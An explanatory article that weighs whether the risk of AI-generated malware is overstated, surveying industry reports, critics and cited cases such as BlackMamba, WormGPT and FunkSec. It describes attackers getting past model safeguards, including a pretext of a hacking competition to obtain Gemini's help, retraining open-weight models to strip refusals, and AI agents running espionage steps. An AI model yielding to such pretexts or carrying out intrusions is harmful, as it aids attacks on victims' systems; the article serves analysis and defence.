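# AI-generated malware: how the industry describes the risk, and whether it is overstated

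## What AI-generated malware means

AI-generated malware is harmful software that people produce or run with the help of a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI developers, security firms and safety advocates have warned about it since 2022, and developers have withheld or restricted some models because hackers might misuse them. Critics reply that the examples are weak, or that hackers could find the same code with a search engine.

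Some of the confusion comes from the term "AI malware", which people have used for a password stealer that a chatbot wrote, a break-in that an AI system carried out largely by itself, and an old virus with "ChatGPT" in its file name. Debunking a claim about the last of these does not refute claims about the other two.

### Malware and its main kinds

NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen official definitions of malware in its glossary. Most describe software that someone intends to use, without authorisation, to expose, alter or block access to another person's data or systems. The definition depends partly on intent, because a program that encrypts a disk to protect its owner can share most of its code with one that encrypts it to extort her. This is one reason it is hard to train a model to refuse the right requests.

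The main kinds differ, as IEEE's *Malware*, an overview from the engineers' association, explains, in how they spread and what they do once installed.

- A virus copies itself into other programs or files and spreads when people open them.
- A worm spreads from computer to computer without anyone opening anything.
- A Trojan horse poses as something the user wants, such as a free game.
- Spyware watches the user, and a data stealer collects passwords and documents and sends them away.
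- Ransomware encrypts files so that its operators can demand payment for the key.
- A backdoor gives an attacker a way back into the machine.
- A rootkit hides other malware from the owner and from security software.

One program can be several of these at once. A Trojan horse often carries a backdoor.

### The stages of an attack

Malware is one part of a larger attack. ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' methods under 15 goals. Only one, "execution", is defined as running malicious code. The others include getting into the network, staying hidden, moving through the network, stealing data, and disrupting or destroying systems.

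In a hypothetical ransomware attack on a law firm, a clerk types her password into a fake login page, and the attackers log in as her. They run a small program that connects back to them, and give it a dull name to avoid notice. They find an administrator's password in a shared spreadsheet and use it, along with the firm's own remote-support software, to get from her computer to the file server. They copy the client files, then run a second program that encrypts the originals.

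The attackers needed malicious code twice. A gang that only wanted to steal the files and threaten to publish them might have needed none, since it could have carried out most of the attack with passwords and the firm's own software. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that intruders moving through a network may install their own remote-access tools or use legitimate credentials with the tools already there, and that the second method may be harder to detect.

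Attackers who turn to AI mostly want help developing malware. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds (560) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move through a victim's network, and Anthropic scored those accounts as riskier than average. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail to classify, so the shares may not hold for attackers in general. They also measure how people used Claude, not whether the malware they developed went on to harm anyone.

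*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, makes the same distinction from the defender's side. In the samples Unit 42 collected, AI had changed how people wrote malicious code but not how the code behaved once it ran, so the usual detection methods still caught it. Palo Alto Networks sells those detection methods and can only report on malware that they detect. Still, writing a malicious program is a different problem from getting it to work inside a defended network, and that distinction doesn't depend on the company's products.

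### Why an exploit is not malware

An exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw in software to gain access or control. Suppose a web server has a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on it. The exploit is the specially made request that triggers the flaw, and the malware is the program the attacker then installs, such as a backdoor. If nobody who could fix the flaw knows about it yet, security researchers call it a zero-day, and use the same word for an exploit that relies on it.

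Malware and exploits can each appear without the other. One sample in Unit 42's collection posed as an installer for Dropbox, the file-sharing service, and put a backdoor on the machine of anyone who ran it. It relied on tricking the user and needed no exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the reverse case, a zero-day exploit that the company's analysts believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Such a bypass gives an attacker access but does not itself steal or encrypt anything.

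An exploit stops working on each machine whose owner installs the fix, while a ransomware program can stay useful for years on any computer where an attacker manages to run it. So a model that finds unknown flaws supplies attackers with something they keep running out of, while a model that writes another ransomware program may not. News reports often call both exploits and ransomware "malware", which confuses much of the argument over whether the risk is exaggerated.

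### Four things under one label

Even without exploits, the label covers at least four things.

| What people report | Where the AI comes in | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written malware | A language model wrote some or all of the code before anyone used it | A man who cannot program gets a chatbot to write a password stealer and emails it to his former colleagues. |
| Model-calling malware | The program queries a language model while it runs, for commands or new code | A fake invoice installs a program that asks an online model which files on the laptop look valuable. |
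| Agent-run attack | An AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools it can operate, chooses and carries out many of the steps | A criminal names a chain of dental clinics in the evening, and by morning an agent has logged in with a leaked password and copied the patient records. |
| Ordinary malware with an AI brand name | Nowhere, except in the name | A website offers "ChatGPT Desktop Pro", which installs a ten-year-old data stealer. |

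Security companies define AI-generated malware differently. *AI Malware*, from the threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future, counts malicious or offensive software that depends on generative AI either for its development or for its behaviour while running. This excludes malware that only borrows an AI brand name, but the paper's five-level scale covers both single experimental scripts and an espionage campaign run through an AI agent. Unit 42 included any sample with AI in its workings, its delivery or merely its branding, such as cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name. Counts based on these two definitions aren't comparable. Any collection of files can also miss an agent-run attack that relies on stolen passwords and ordinary administration tools, because such an attack may leave no malicious file.

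Model-calling malware is the easiest of the four for an outsider to recognise. In the talk *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne pointed out that much of it contains its instructions to the model and the access key for the model provider's service, which defenders can search for. AI-written malware may contain no such evidence. Analysts usually infer that a model helped write it from the style of the code, such as far more explanation than a criminal would bother to write, and a careful author can delete the explanations. Any count of AI-written malware is therefore probably too low, by an amount nobody knows.

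Agent-run attacks are different in kind from the rest because the AI carries out the attack and may not write any malware. Guru and colleagues contrast the usual use of Claude as a code-writing assistant with a 2025 espionage campaign whose operators had connected it to standard security-testing tools. In that campaign, Claude ran the commands and decided what to probe next, while people set the direction and controlled the final removal of data.

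### Safeguards, and why open-weight models largely escape them

Developers try to prevent this with layers of safeguards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes three relevant ones. The company trains the model to recognise and decline requests for malicious code. It also runs classifiers, separate models that check conversations as they happen. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to make malware, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Staff also investigate patterns of misuse and can close accounts.

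Malicious requests are hard to identify because defenders ask for many of the same things as attackers. Security testers, for example, write exploits to find out whether a client's systems would withstand them. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an Anthropic help page, divides these requests into two groups. The company blocks work with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, even for users it has approved through its verification programme. It also blocks exploit work by default, but security professionals can apply for access.

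Attackers can sometimes get past a model's refusal by lying about their purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how a China-linked attacker asked Gemini, Google's model, to find weaknesses on a system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini refused, but gave useful help after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. Google's analysts observed that the same questions from a real contestant would have been harmless. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put sophisticated attackers' success rate against safeguards at around half when they had ten attempts.

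A closed model runs on its developer's servers, where staff can quickly improve a classifier or ban a user who got past the safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. When users run one on their own machines, the developer has no account to ban, and there is no classifier unless the user installs one. The developer also cannot recall the files. The only safeguard included in the download is the model's trained refusals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that researchers have shown that further training on harmful examples can disable them. According to Unit 42, WormGPT, a chatbot that its maker began selling to criminals in 2023, reportedly started as an open model called GPT-J, which the maker said he had retrained on malware-related data.

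Developers can still filter dangerous material out of the training data before release, or try to make the model resistant to retraining. OpenAI reported that its open gpt-oss models stayed below its threshold for high capability even after deliberately harmful retraining. That seems reassuring about how capable those models were, more than about whether their refusals held. The reassurance may not last, because the 2026 report put the best open-weight models about one year behind the best closed ones.

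### Four questions inside "overstated"

People who call the risk overstated may be denying any of four things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

- Can models do it? A laboratory test can answer this, or a proof of concept, which is code made to show that a technique is possible.
- Do they add anything? This is a question about uplift, meaning how much better, faster or cheaper a person does a task with a model than with the other tools available.
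- Is it happening? The evidence has to come from real attacks, for instance from telemetry, the records that security products send back from customers' machines.
- Does it justify withholding a model? That depends on the first three answers, but also on what defenders would lose and on whether attackers could simply use another model.

Even if AI models can produce malicious code, that doesn't mean attackers are using it in working attacks. PROMPTFLUX, a program that Google Threat Intelligence Group found in 2025, called Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The program was at least partial evidence that models can do this. But it was unfinished, and Google judged it unable to compromise a victim's device, so it was not an example of a working attack.

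The 560 banned accounts are good evidence that people use a model to develop malware, but poor evidence of uplift. Some of those people could have bought a ready-made kit or copied published code, in which case the marginal risk (what the model adds beyond existing tools) would be small. Attacks that only borrow an AI brand name are also real, but no model contributed to them.

Agent-run attacks complicate the sceptic's case because they may add speed more than novelty. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google had found at least one operation in which software built on language models turned newly published fixes into working exploits and launched them with no human involved. Google's analysts added that such intrusions still worked the same way, with attackers getting in through stolen credentials and unpatched systems. Critics can truthfully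 say that the method is not new, but a defender who now has hours instead of days to install a fix still has a new problem.

Whether to withhold a model is the question least connected to the others. Someone could accept that a model helps attackers and that attackers are using it, yet oppose restricting it because an open-weight model offers the same help. It is also possible to think AI-written malware is mostly hype and still want a particular model held back because it finds zero-days. A record of real attacks can only cover models that attackers have been able to use, and a developer has to decide about a new model before any such record exists. Guru and colleagues drew their figures from generally available versions of Claude, so the 832 accounts are little guide to what attackers would do with Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model that they described as approaching the most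 skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws.

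## What AI developers and safety advocates say about the risk

Public warnings about AI and malware mostly make one or more of four claims:

- Models let unskilled people make malware.
- Models let attackers work faster and attack more often.
- Models help malware escape detection.
- Models let attacks run without people.

A single report often makes all four claims, but some can be true while others are false. If a gang of experienced programmers doubles its output with a chatbot, that supports the claim about speed but is irrelevant to the one about novices.

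### Unskilled people can make malware

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) listed among its main findings that "AI has lowered the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime." The company said that criminals with few technical skills were doing things that used to take years of training, such as developing ransomware. In one case, a ransomware seller apparently could not have built the product without Claude.

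A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, used stronger wording in the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." The task it described had also changed, from making malware to sustaining a campaign against many victims, which Anthropic said would have required many skilled operators just a year earlier. One of the attackers it cited as evidence was a state espionage operator, not an amateur. Some of this evidence seems to concern how few people an attack needs rather than how little they need to know.

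Google's warning concerns what novices can buy. Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence work, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a maturing black market in AI tools had "lowered the barrier to entry for less sophisticated, poorly-resourced threat actors". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, makes the same point and mentions AI-generated ransomware among the goods on sale. But criminals were selling ready-made ransomware long before chatbots existed, so the fact that novices can buy it is weak evidence that they can now make it.

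The claim that a model helps novices make malware is true if people who can't program produce working malware more often with the model than with a search engine and the rest of the internet. If novices succeed about as often without the model, or fail either way, the claim is false for that model, regardless of how many of them try.

Figures from banned accounts can't settle whether AI has made attackers' skill matter less. Guru and colleagues found that the technical skill of the 832 attackers they studied correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk scores, as one would expect if it had. But the score measures how much an account should concern Anthropic. It adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact, so an account can score highly with no known victims. An unskilled attacker who gets a lot of help from the model may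 therefore score highly without harming anyone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more careful, judging that AI had contributed only a little to the rise in stolen data and passwords, but that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without it. The claim about novices could therefore be true of some attackers even if they account for little of the overall rise.

### Attackers work faster and attack more often

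In October 2025 OpenAI made a modest version of the claim that AI speeds up attackers. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability". People can cite that sentence as a warning about speed or as reassurance about capability.

Google was less reassuring in September 2026. John Hultquist, chief analyst of its threat intelligence group, warned of "a scaled, faster adversary" in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, and said defenders could assume that every attacker used AI "in some capacity". That is probably right, but the phrase includes minor uses, such as a spy having a chatbot translate an email.

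ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* described the most striking case in the same Google research. Criminals broke into an organisation's cloud account, then used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that collected thousands of other people's credentials, all in under six hours. That is fast, but the article doesn't include how long the same criminals would have needed without the agents, so it is unclear how much time AI saved them.

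In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defined uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it, and looked for it in speed, scale and depth. Uplift is the right quantity to measure, but the report's case studies follow attackers who used AI, so an analyst has to judge how much harm they would have caused without it.

The claim is true only if attackers with AI need less time per victim, or reach more victims, than similar attackers without it. A rise in recorded attacks isn't enough to show this, because the rise could reflect either AI assistance or better detection, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. The report calls AI's effect on the frequency of attacks unknown. Speeding up one step also doesn't always speed up the whole attack. A gang that writes its ransomware in a day instead of a month gains little if it spends the rest of the year looking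 for a way into a network.

### Malware escapes detection

Google (2025) warned in a short public summary that attackers had malware that could "change its code on the fly to bypass detection systems". The full report, from Google Threat Intelligence Group, called some of these programs experimental. In February 2026, the group still had not seen such experiments transform the threat.

Whether changing malware's code helps it evade detection depends on how the defender looks for it. Some security products compare files with known malicious code, and rewriting a file can defeat them. Others monitor what a program does when it runs, so a rewritten program that still encrypts every document on the disk still looks like ransomware. Malware developers were also disguising their code automatically well before language models. The claim that AI helps malware evade detection therefore needs evidence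 that AI-altered malware survives longer than malware altered with older tools, against products that use both kinds of detection. The usual methods still caught Unit 42's samples, which is evidence against the claim.

In the accounts studied by Guru and colleagues, 84.4% of attackers sought AI help with some form of evasion. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described LONGSTREAM, a program used against Ukrainian organisations and padded with harmless code that a model had probably written. The program checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, apparently to look like routine administrative software. Google's analysts did find it, but that doesn't tell us how long it went unnoticed.

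Anthropic provided better evidence in September 2026, when it reported that a Russian espionage group had set up AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it until they no longer detected it. Anthropic concluded that, "at least in theory", AI had shifted the burden back onto defenders, because new detections could now stop working faster than defenders developed them. Confirming this would require records of how long new detections stayed useful before and after attackers adopted such agents.

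### Attacks run without people

By August 2025, Anthropic was saying that criminals were using AI models to carry out sophisticated attacks, as well as to get advice on them. That November, it reported an espionage campaign that it said had run "without substantial human intervention". In a September 2026 report, it said AI had directly carried out or orchestrated most of the operations described, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had taken.

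The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, was less alarming. It said that nobody had reported a real attack that AI ran from start to finish, and that systems attempting long sequences of steps in research settings lost track of what they had done, issued irrelevant commands and got stuck on simple errors. Part of that assessment is now out of date because of the fully automated exploit operation that Markovic reported later in the year.

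"Without people" is also vague. It might mean that nobody types the commands, that nobody steps in when something goes wrong, or that nobody picks the victim. Investigators could use activity logs to check which of these holds, and especially whether the attack would have stalled if the operator had stepped away. An attack can use an agent and still depend on people. Four in five of the attackers studied by Guru and colleagues misused Claude Code, a programming tool that can run commands itself, but few used it to move through a victim's network.

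Even partial autonomy can make an attack worse. A person who makes four decisions while an agent makes the other thousand can probably run several attacks at once.

### How the wording moved from malware to exploits

In 2023 the security company HYAS presented a program called EyeSpy as fully autonomous malware that could reason, plan and attack by itself, and warned of undetectable threats to come. The following year, Kosinski reported the doubts of IBM's own specialists in an article for the company, *Forget the fearmongering. To fight AI-generated malware, focus on cybersecurity fundamentals*. Ruben Boonen, an IBM specialist who stages mock attacks on the company's clients, didn't think EyeSpy would have worked on any of them. At that point IBM had found no attackers using AI to generate new malware in the wild.

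By 2025 developers could draw on records of what their own users had tried to do, and they wrote about other kinds of misuse as well as malware. In the largest case in its August 2025 report, Anthropic described an extortionist who hit at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish stolen data, without using ransomware. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mainly about scams and covert propaganda. Neither the extortion case nor OpenAI's case studies are good evidence about malware, although both appeared under headings about malicious use.

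In 2026 attention moved to exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group led its May report with a zero-day that it believed criminals had developed with AI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, linked the danger to "public safety and critical infrastructure" and attributed it to agents that find and exploit flaws. It also conceded that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate". In September, Anthropic argued that the talk of exploits had distracted from how AI helps attackers at every other step.

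| When | Who | What the warning was mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | HYAS | Malware that plans and attacks by itself |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Ransomware, extortion and fraud by people with little skill |
| October 2025 | Nimmo and colleagues at OpenAI | Familiar methods, carried out faster |
| November 2025 | Joyce at Google | Malware that calls a model while it runs |
| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Whole attacks, including those on infrastructure |
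| May 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Exploits, then malware and agents |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Campaigns that agents largely carry out |

The confidence did not rise steadily. In November 2025 Joyce announced "a new phase" in attackers' use of AI. Three months later Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had not seen state hackers gain "breakthrough capabilities". By May the group was describing AI use on an industrial scale. These statements can all be true, since a new kind of malware may matter very little at first, but each one alone would give a reader quite a different impression of the risk.

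People who want tighter rules have sometimes described the risk in much stronger terms than the developers. After Anthropic published a report on spying against companies and governments, US Senator Chris Murphy wrote "This is going to destroy us - sooner than we think" unless regulation became a national priority, according to Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*. His forecast was about AI in general, so no count of malware could confirm or refute it.

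### The warning as an argument

Put together, these statements support an argument for restricting models. Each premise needs its own evidence.

1. Models can write working malware, or find and exploit flaws. *Laboratory tests, proofs of concept and the well-known examples bear on this.*
2. They help attackers more than search engines, published code, ready-made kits and other models do. *Uplift experiments and side-by-side comparisons test it.*
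3. Some attackers lack exactly what the models supply. *The evidence is in individual cases, and in studies of where attacks stall.*
4. As a result attackers do more damage, even after defenders respond. *Telemetry and records of real incidents test this.*
5. Limiting a release keeps the help from attackers for long enough to matter. *This depends on how quickly rival and open-weight models catch up, and on whether restricted models leak.*
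6. The damage avoided is greater than what defenders, researchers and ordinary users lose. *The record of past restrictions bears on it, including the flaws that vetted users fixed.*
7. So developers should limit releases.

The claim about unskilled people is a version of premises 2 and 3 combined. The claims about speed, evasion and autonomy mostly support premise 4. None of these claims concerns premise 5 or 6.

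The argument depends most on premise 5. Transformer observed that open-weight models would eventually be able to run operations like the one in Anthropic's espionage report, so a restriction only delays attackers, perhaps by a year. Defenders can use that time to fix flaws but not to make ransomware obsolete, so the case for restriction is stronger for models that find zero-days than for models that write malware.

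How strong the premises need to be also depends on what "limit" means. Blocking requests for ransomware barely affects legitimate users, so a small benefit would justify it. Withholding a whole model deprives them of a great deal, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even overly strict refusals can hamper defenders.

### The argument from motive

Many critics attack the people making the argument rather than its premises. In November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the espionage report by accusing Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence" (The Stack, *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*). He was answering Murphy's call for regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

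Critics here use "regulatory capture" to mean that leading companies use safety rules to burden their rivals, though the term usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had made the charge a month earlier. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. That dispute began before the espionage report came out, with a post about how unpredictable AI is, and had little to do with hacking.

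The accusation that AI developers are fear-mongering predates most of the evidence. In October 2023, LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of fear-mongering and "massive corporate lobbying", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Altman has since complained of "fear-based marketing" himself.

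AI developers have a commercial interest in how the risk is described. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open-weight ones. Warnings can also bring in customers. In *Anthropic* (2025), Constellation Research thought the August 2025 report was winning the company credibility with businesses. The essay *Against credulous AI hype* suggested that Anthropic was promoting an unreleased model ahead of its stock market listing.

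But the same facts can also support the opposite conclusion. heise online's *Threat report* expressed surprise at how bluntly Anthropic had described the harm done with its own product. Axios reported that Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply. Those rules would apply to Anthropic too, although a large company can afford them more easily than a small one.

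Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, and some of their claims have been poorly supported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* recounts how researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-enabled. They apparently assumed that any gang known to use AI for anything also used it to write malware. Other researchers objected, and the report temporarily disappeared. Consultants can also exaggerate the claims they repeat. Anthropic wrote that agents made defence "increasingly difficult", but Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* said that AI was scaling cybercrime "faster than we can defend against it".

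Advocates of regulation have an interest in urgency, since a frightening incident makes their case more persuasive. Critics have interests too. LeCun has since founded AMI Labs, an open-source AI company that raised €1 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). Techdirt quoted anonymous accounts of executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta who feared that tighter rules would help Anthropic and OpenAI keep their lead. Google is on both sides, since its analysts also publish warnings about the risk.

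In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic, which had itself been accused of scaring people with thin evidence, objected in a statement quoted by Lawfare that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow way around its safeguards. LeCun also condemned the block, which suggests that his belief in openness isn't merely a way of attacking Anthropic.

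A warning can be true even if the person giving it would profit from being believed. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking" their concern. That answers the accusation of cynicism, but they could still be wrong.

A motive does justify checking the claims, especially for selective reporting. Anthropic said that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. Even if every case is accurate, the overall impression could still be too alarming. In the full version of its August 2025 report, Anthropic also wrote that its cases probably reflected patterns across all the leading models, which is a broad conclusion to draw from the users of one model.

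Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, proposed discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until outsiders can verify them. This is a reasonable, if a little strict, rule about testimony, and it should apply equally to companies that call the risk small. It matters most where only the company can see the evidence, as with Anthropic's account of its banned users, which outsiders have to take largely on trust. But anyone with access to a model and a group of willing novices can test Anthropic's claim that the model helps novices write malware.

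## The examples usually cited

Articles about AI malware tend to cite the same dozen or so programs. Security companies and a university built some as demonstrations, criminals sold others, and hackers working for the Russian government used at least one against Ukraine. Lists of "AI malware" often mix these three kinds together. For each program, it helps to know what the model did, whether the result worked and whether it harmed anyone.

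### BlackMamba and EyeSpy

In 2023 the security company HYAS built two programs to show what attackers might do with language models. One of them, BlackMamba, was a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. According to Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023), BlackMamba had a model write new keylogging code each time it ran, then sent the stolen keystrokes out through Microsoft Teams. The malicious code existed only in the computer's memory. HYAS expected security products to miss the program because its code kept changing and it contacted only services that companies trust.

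HYAS tested BlackMamba against what it called an "industry leading" product for monitoring how programs behave, and often got no alerts. HYAS concluded that such malware was "virtually undetectable", but it didn't name the product, which makes the result hard to check. BlackMamba was a proof of concept and had no victims.

SentinelOne, which sells the kind of product that BlackMamba supposedly defeated, replied that none of this was new. Its *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* lists tricks that earlier attackers used: hiding traffic in services such as Dropbox, changing code from copy to copy, and keeping it in memory. Kevin Henson, who analyses malware for IBM, made much the same point to Kosinski. This is a good answer to the claim that BlackMamba was a new kind of threat, but it doesn't explain the missing alerts, since an old trick can still get past a particular product. It is also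 unclear whether the model helped BlackMamba avoid detection. If an ordinary keylogger with the same disguises would have gone unnoticed too, HYAS had found a weakness in a security product but learned nothing about AI.

HYAS's *EyeSpy Proof-of-Concept* describes a more ambitious program, which looked through the software on a computer, used a model to choose the application most worth spying on, and then wrote and corrected the code to do it. HYAS called EyeSpy "an opportunistic predator", but explained further down the same page that it wasn't "fully weaponized" and that the company had held parts back so that criminals couldn't use the work as a manual. Withholding them was responsible, but it made the claims harder to test. Ruben Boonen, the IBM specialist who doubted that EyeSpy would work on his clients, told Kosinski he had yet to see a demonstration where AI enabled something that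 was impossible without it.

HYAS deserves some credit for guessing how attackers' use of AI would develop. Two years later, the extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report let Claude decide which data to steal, although Claude worked from the attacker's side, not inside a program on the victims' computers.

### WormGPT

The maker of WormGPT, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, advertised the chatbot to criminals as a ChatGPT without the rules. He told Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about cybercrime, that roughly 200 customers had paid for it. Licences cost between 500 and 5,000 euros. He had sold a data stealer before. He promised buyers on one forum that malware from WormGPT would almost certainly get past most antivirus products.

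He was more modest with the journalist. He said anyone who tested WormGPT could see that it was no different from other uncensored models, or from ChatGPT once a user had bypassed its restrictions. By August 2023 he had started blocking requests about ransomware.

WormGPT drew attention through a test in which SlashNext, a security firm, asked it for an email that would pressure an employee into paying a fake invoice. SlashNext called the results "unsettling". A persuasive email is useful to a criminal, but it is poor evidence that the chatbot can write malware such as a working data stealer.

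Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, said in Expel's *AI malware* (2026) that using WormGPT is "like trying to paint your house with a toothbrush". The article describes WormGPT as an open-source model with a prompt telling it to help people do malicious things, and attributes the press coverage almost entirely to the name and the concept. Hutchins works for Expel, which sells detection services, so he has some reason to present AI malware as something good detection can handle. But WormGPT's maker had more or less agreed with his view of the tool three years earlier.

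The maker of the original WormGPT closed it, blaming bad publicity, and others have since sold chatbots under the same name. Unit 42 tested one that it calls WormGPT 4, which its sellers began advertising in September 2025 for $50 a month. When Unit 42 asked for a program that would lock all the PDF files on a Windows computer, the chatbot immediately produced a working script. Unit 42 described the script as rudimentary, yet concluded that the chatbot let novices launch operations "previously reserved for knowledgeable hackers". That conclusion goes well beyond what the test showed, because a novice with this script would still have to get it onto somebody's computer, past the antivirus software, and then collect a ransom. Hutchins may have been talking about a different WormGPT from the one Unit 42 tested.

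Such a chatbot's abilities depend mostly on the underlying model, and sellers lie about which model they use. Xanthorox, another criminal service, claimed to run its own private AI, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it used several commercial products, including Gemini. An assessment of one of these chatbots could therefore go out of date as soon as the seller switches to a better model.

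### Malware that a model helped write

FunkSec, a ransomware gang that appeared in late 2024, is a common example of AI helping beginners. The security company Check Point reported in January 2025 that the gang had listed more than 85 victims in a single month, that its members seemed inexperienced, and that AI had probably helped them write their tools. But Check Point also found that much of the data FunkSec published came from older leaks. The number of victims is therefore doubtful, because a gang that recycles old leaks can add names to its list without using malware. FunkSec is reasonable evidence that beginners can build working ransomware with AI's help, but much weaker evidence that doing so made them successful.

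Anthropic's strongest example for the same claim is the seller who apparently needed Claude to build ransomware. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the full version of its August 2025 warning, the seller was operating from the UK and had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware alone cost $400, a kit with software for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

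Anthropic judged the ransomware "capable" and inferred from how the seller used Claude that the seller couldn't have written the encryption, or fixed the complicated parts when they broke, without it. Somebody who asks a model for everything might be lazy rather than incapable, though a person reading the exchanges can often tell the difference. A larger gap in the evidence is that Anthropic named no victims and gave no sales figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether anyone bought or used the ransomware. Anthropic nevertheless concluded from this one seller that AI had "effectively removed" the technical barrier to developing ransomware.

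Hutchins got a different result when he posed as a novice and asked a model for malware. "You tend to get malware that just doesn't work," he told Expel. When he posed as someone with moderate skills, he got programs that used very common techniques, which antivirus products are best at catching. These findings don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. The seller's product gained features over several stages of development as the prompting continued, and a person with a product to sell may persist much longer than a researcher running a test. An expert posing as a novice may also behave quite differently from a real novice.

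The same Anthropic report includes a developer with the opposite profile, a Russian speaker who knew the inner workings of Windows well and used Claude mainly to turn that knowledge into code. The case has more to do with speed than with novices, though Anthropic put it under the heading "No-code malware development campaign". Within two hours of Claude writing the code, samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products. The uploads came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, and Anthropic took them as a sign that the malware might already be in use. That is plausible, but malware developers also upload their own work to see which products recognise it.

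The model's known contribution to CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM was smaller and odder. Google Threat Intelligence Group found both programs in attacks on Ukrainian organisations that it linked to Russia. Each contained a lot of code that did nothing, apparently to hide the malicious code. Comments in CANFAIL's code identified certain blocks as unused. Google's analysts inferred that the attacker had asked a model for filler and that the model had labelled it. LONGSTREAM, which fetches other malware, repeatedly checked the daylight-saving setting.

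Attackers actually used both programs, unlike most of the famous examples. But padding malware with useless code is an old trick, and Google did not report whether the padding fooled any security product. A note saying that the code is filler would seem to help the analyst more than the attacker. Google's summary cited AI-made filler as an example of how AI helps malware avoid detection, but the two programs show only that attackers are trying this.

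A script that the security company Huntress recovered from an attack on 3 June 2026 is better documented. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the attack. The attacker logged in to a company's server with a stolen password and, within minutes, ran a script that listed the users, computers and groups on the network. About half an hour later, the attacker started a legitimate program for moving files to cloud storage, one that Huntress often sees thieves use. The attacker then used a well-known hacking tool to look for more shared folders.

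The evidence that a model wrote the script is unusually strong. Its title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had pasted error messages back into a chatbot until the errors stopped. The script tried five ways of finding the same server, and the last one still contained an example name that the attacker had forgotten to replace. It also produced a neatly formatted report on the network, which an attacker has little need for.

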